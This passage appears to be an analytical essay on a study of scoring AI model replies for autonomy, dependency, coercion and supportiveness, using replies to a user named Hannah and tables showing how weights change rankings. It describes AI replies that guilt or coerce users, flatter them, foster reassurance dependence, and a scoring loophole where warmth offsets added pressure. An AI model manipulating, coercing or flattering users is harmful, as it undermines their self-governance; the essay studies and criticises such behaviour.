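- overprotection, in which the assistant takes over things the user could manage;
- manipulative care, in which it presents control as concern;
- protective coercion, in which it uses fear or guilt to push someone towards safety.

The remaining categories cover building autonomy through non-directive guidance and remembering the limits a user has set. The guilt-based reply to Hannah is a clear case of protective coercion. A year of approving replies could easily produce reassurance dependence.

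On 200 test conversations, the system had an average utility of 0.41. This was 0.25 higher than a model trained only to imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and 0.07 higher than a model trained on pairs of replies where one is marked as better (preference optimisation).

These gains are small on a scale that runs from about −10 to 4.5. Roughly four-fifths of the larger gain comes from a fall in the coercion score from 2.05 to 1.89, while the autonomy score rose by only 0.02. The evidence that the system put slightly less pressure on people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more self-governing. The same kind of automatic scoring both chose the replies and measured the improvement, which makes some improvement almost inevitable. One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14 and the fine-tuned model's in 10, a split that could easily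 arise by chance. Manir and Oates describe this as a pilot and don't treat it as conclusive.

When used alone, the care signal's cautious replies did worse than the fine-tuned model, with an average utility of −0.15. The researchers attributed this to the replies' lack of variety.

### How the ranking depends on the weights

Suppose an evaluator gives Hannah's four replies these scores:

| Reply | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Supportiveness |
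|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Approving | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Frank | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Guilt-based | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The frank reply gets 2 for coercion because it puts slight pressure on her. The next table shows each reply's utility with the published weights and with one weight changed at a time.

| Weights | Balanced | Approving | Frank | Guilt-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
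| As published | 1.45 | −1.50 | **1.55** | −6.55 |
| Coercion raised from 1.25 to 1.50 | **1.20** | −1.75 | 1.05 | −7.80 |
| Supportiveness raised from 0.35 to 2.00 | 4.75 | **6.75** | 6.50 | −3.25 |

The same formula can favor any of the three replies, depending on the weights. With the published weights, the frank reply scores highest by a small margin. Slightly more weight on avoiding pressure would favor the balanced reply, and much more weight on making Hannah feel supported would favor praising her.

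The guilt-based reply comes last each time. No choice of weights could rank it above the balanced reply, which is at least as good on all four scores, unless the evaluator rewarded coercion or dependency. Scoring replies on several dimensions can therefore let an evaluator confidently rule out a bad reply even when none of the others is clearly best.

Ordinary words work in a similar way. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that comparisons using words like "healthy" are often vague. If Bill has strong muscles and a mediocre heart, and Suzy has weaker muscles and a better heart, it may be unclear which of them is healthier, because there are several acceptable ways to weigh muscles against heart. "More respectful of autonomy" is probably vague too, and a utility given to two decimal places can hide that vagueness.

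Adding up the scores creates another difficulty. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, examine the problem of combining dimensions measured on different kinds of scale. The formula treats every step on a scale as the same size, so moving from no pressure to slight pressure counts as much as moving from heavy pressure to threats, which few people would agree with.

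The scores also depend on a theory of autonomy. In the benchmark, good guidance is "non-directive", so an evaluator trained on it might well give the frank reply a lower autonomy score for containing an opinion. If that score fell from 5 to 4, the reply's utility would drop to 0.55 and the balanced reply would score clearly higher under the published weights. The formula would not then be independent evidence that withholding opinions is better. It also has no separate score for whether Hannah has real options, whether she would accept the influence or whether anyone has asked for her reasons.

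### Who should set the weights

Manir and Oates set the weights by hand and suggest that later systems could learn them from people's preferences or from the long-term results of conversations. Learning from preferences would probably increase the weight on supportiveness, since people in the sycophancy experiments rated flattering replies more highly. Long-term results would be a better guide, but somebody would first have to decide which results were good, and Hannah being at home with her mother in two years could be judged a success or a failure.

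It seems best to divide the judging and let Hannah settle the close contest between the frank and balanced replies, since it depends largely on what sort of adviser she wants. She could say in advance whether she wants the assistant's opinion on personal decisions, and change her mind later. Some people who would benefit from a challenge will turn these opinions off, but that is a drawback of letting people choose their advisers, and they already face it with friends.

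Manipulation needs a fixed limit. In the formula, raising supportiveness from 1 to 5 adds 1.40, which more than offsets an extra point of coercion, so a sufficiently warm reply could apply more pressure without scoring lower. The researchers' design partly guards against this by excluding replies whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold that depends on how vulnerable the user seems. A provider should publish any such limit so that outsiders can test it, and shouldn't set it alone, since the provider may profit from users' dependence.

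Most users would probably never change the setting, so the provider would still be choosing it for them. There is a good case for making frankness the default when a decision is hard to reverse, since Hannah can ignore an opinion tonight but may not be able to get her place back in October.

### What a transcript leaves out

Each verdict on the replies to Hannah relies on guesses about her life. An evaluator reading the conversation can't tell whether her mother has begged her to go, whether her father would throw her out if she went, or whether she has spent weeks talking it over with a teacher. Any of these could change which reply was best. If the teacher has already asked her all the hard questions, she may only want help with the letter.

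The benchmark avoids this problem by supplying a record of the user's goals, limits, preferences, commitments, stress and vulnerability with each conversation. In one example, a student who has fallen behind is thinking of working all night. According to the record, the student doesn't want all-nighters, prefers encouragement to pressure, and has a vulnerability of 0.72. An assistant has no such record about Hannah. The model that estimates vulnerability did fairly well, with its estimates correlating at 0.67 with the right answers. But it worked from these records, and the example record includes the vulnerability score itself, so the result may be weak evidence of how well a system could judge vulnerability from a real person's messages.

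A single transcript also can't show whether the assistant treats people evenly. To check, a reviewer could send it Hannah's message again with only the name changed to Tom. If it tells Hannah how loving she is but tells Tom to think of his career, each reply looks worse than it did alone.

The conversation may also end before the most important part happens. Suppose Hannah reads the frank reply and doesn't answer. She may have gone downstairs to ask her mother what she wants, or she may have felt accused and turned the place down that night. With Hannah's permission, a researcher could ask her a month later what she did and why. The researcher would learn even more by asking about her next hard decision, and whether she took herself into account before anyone reminded her to.
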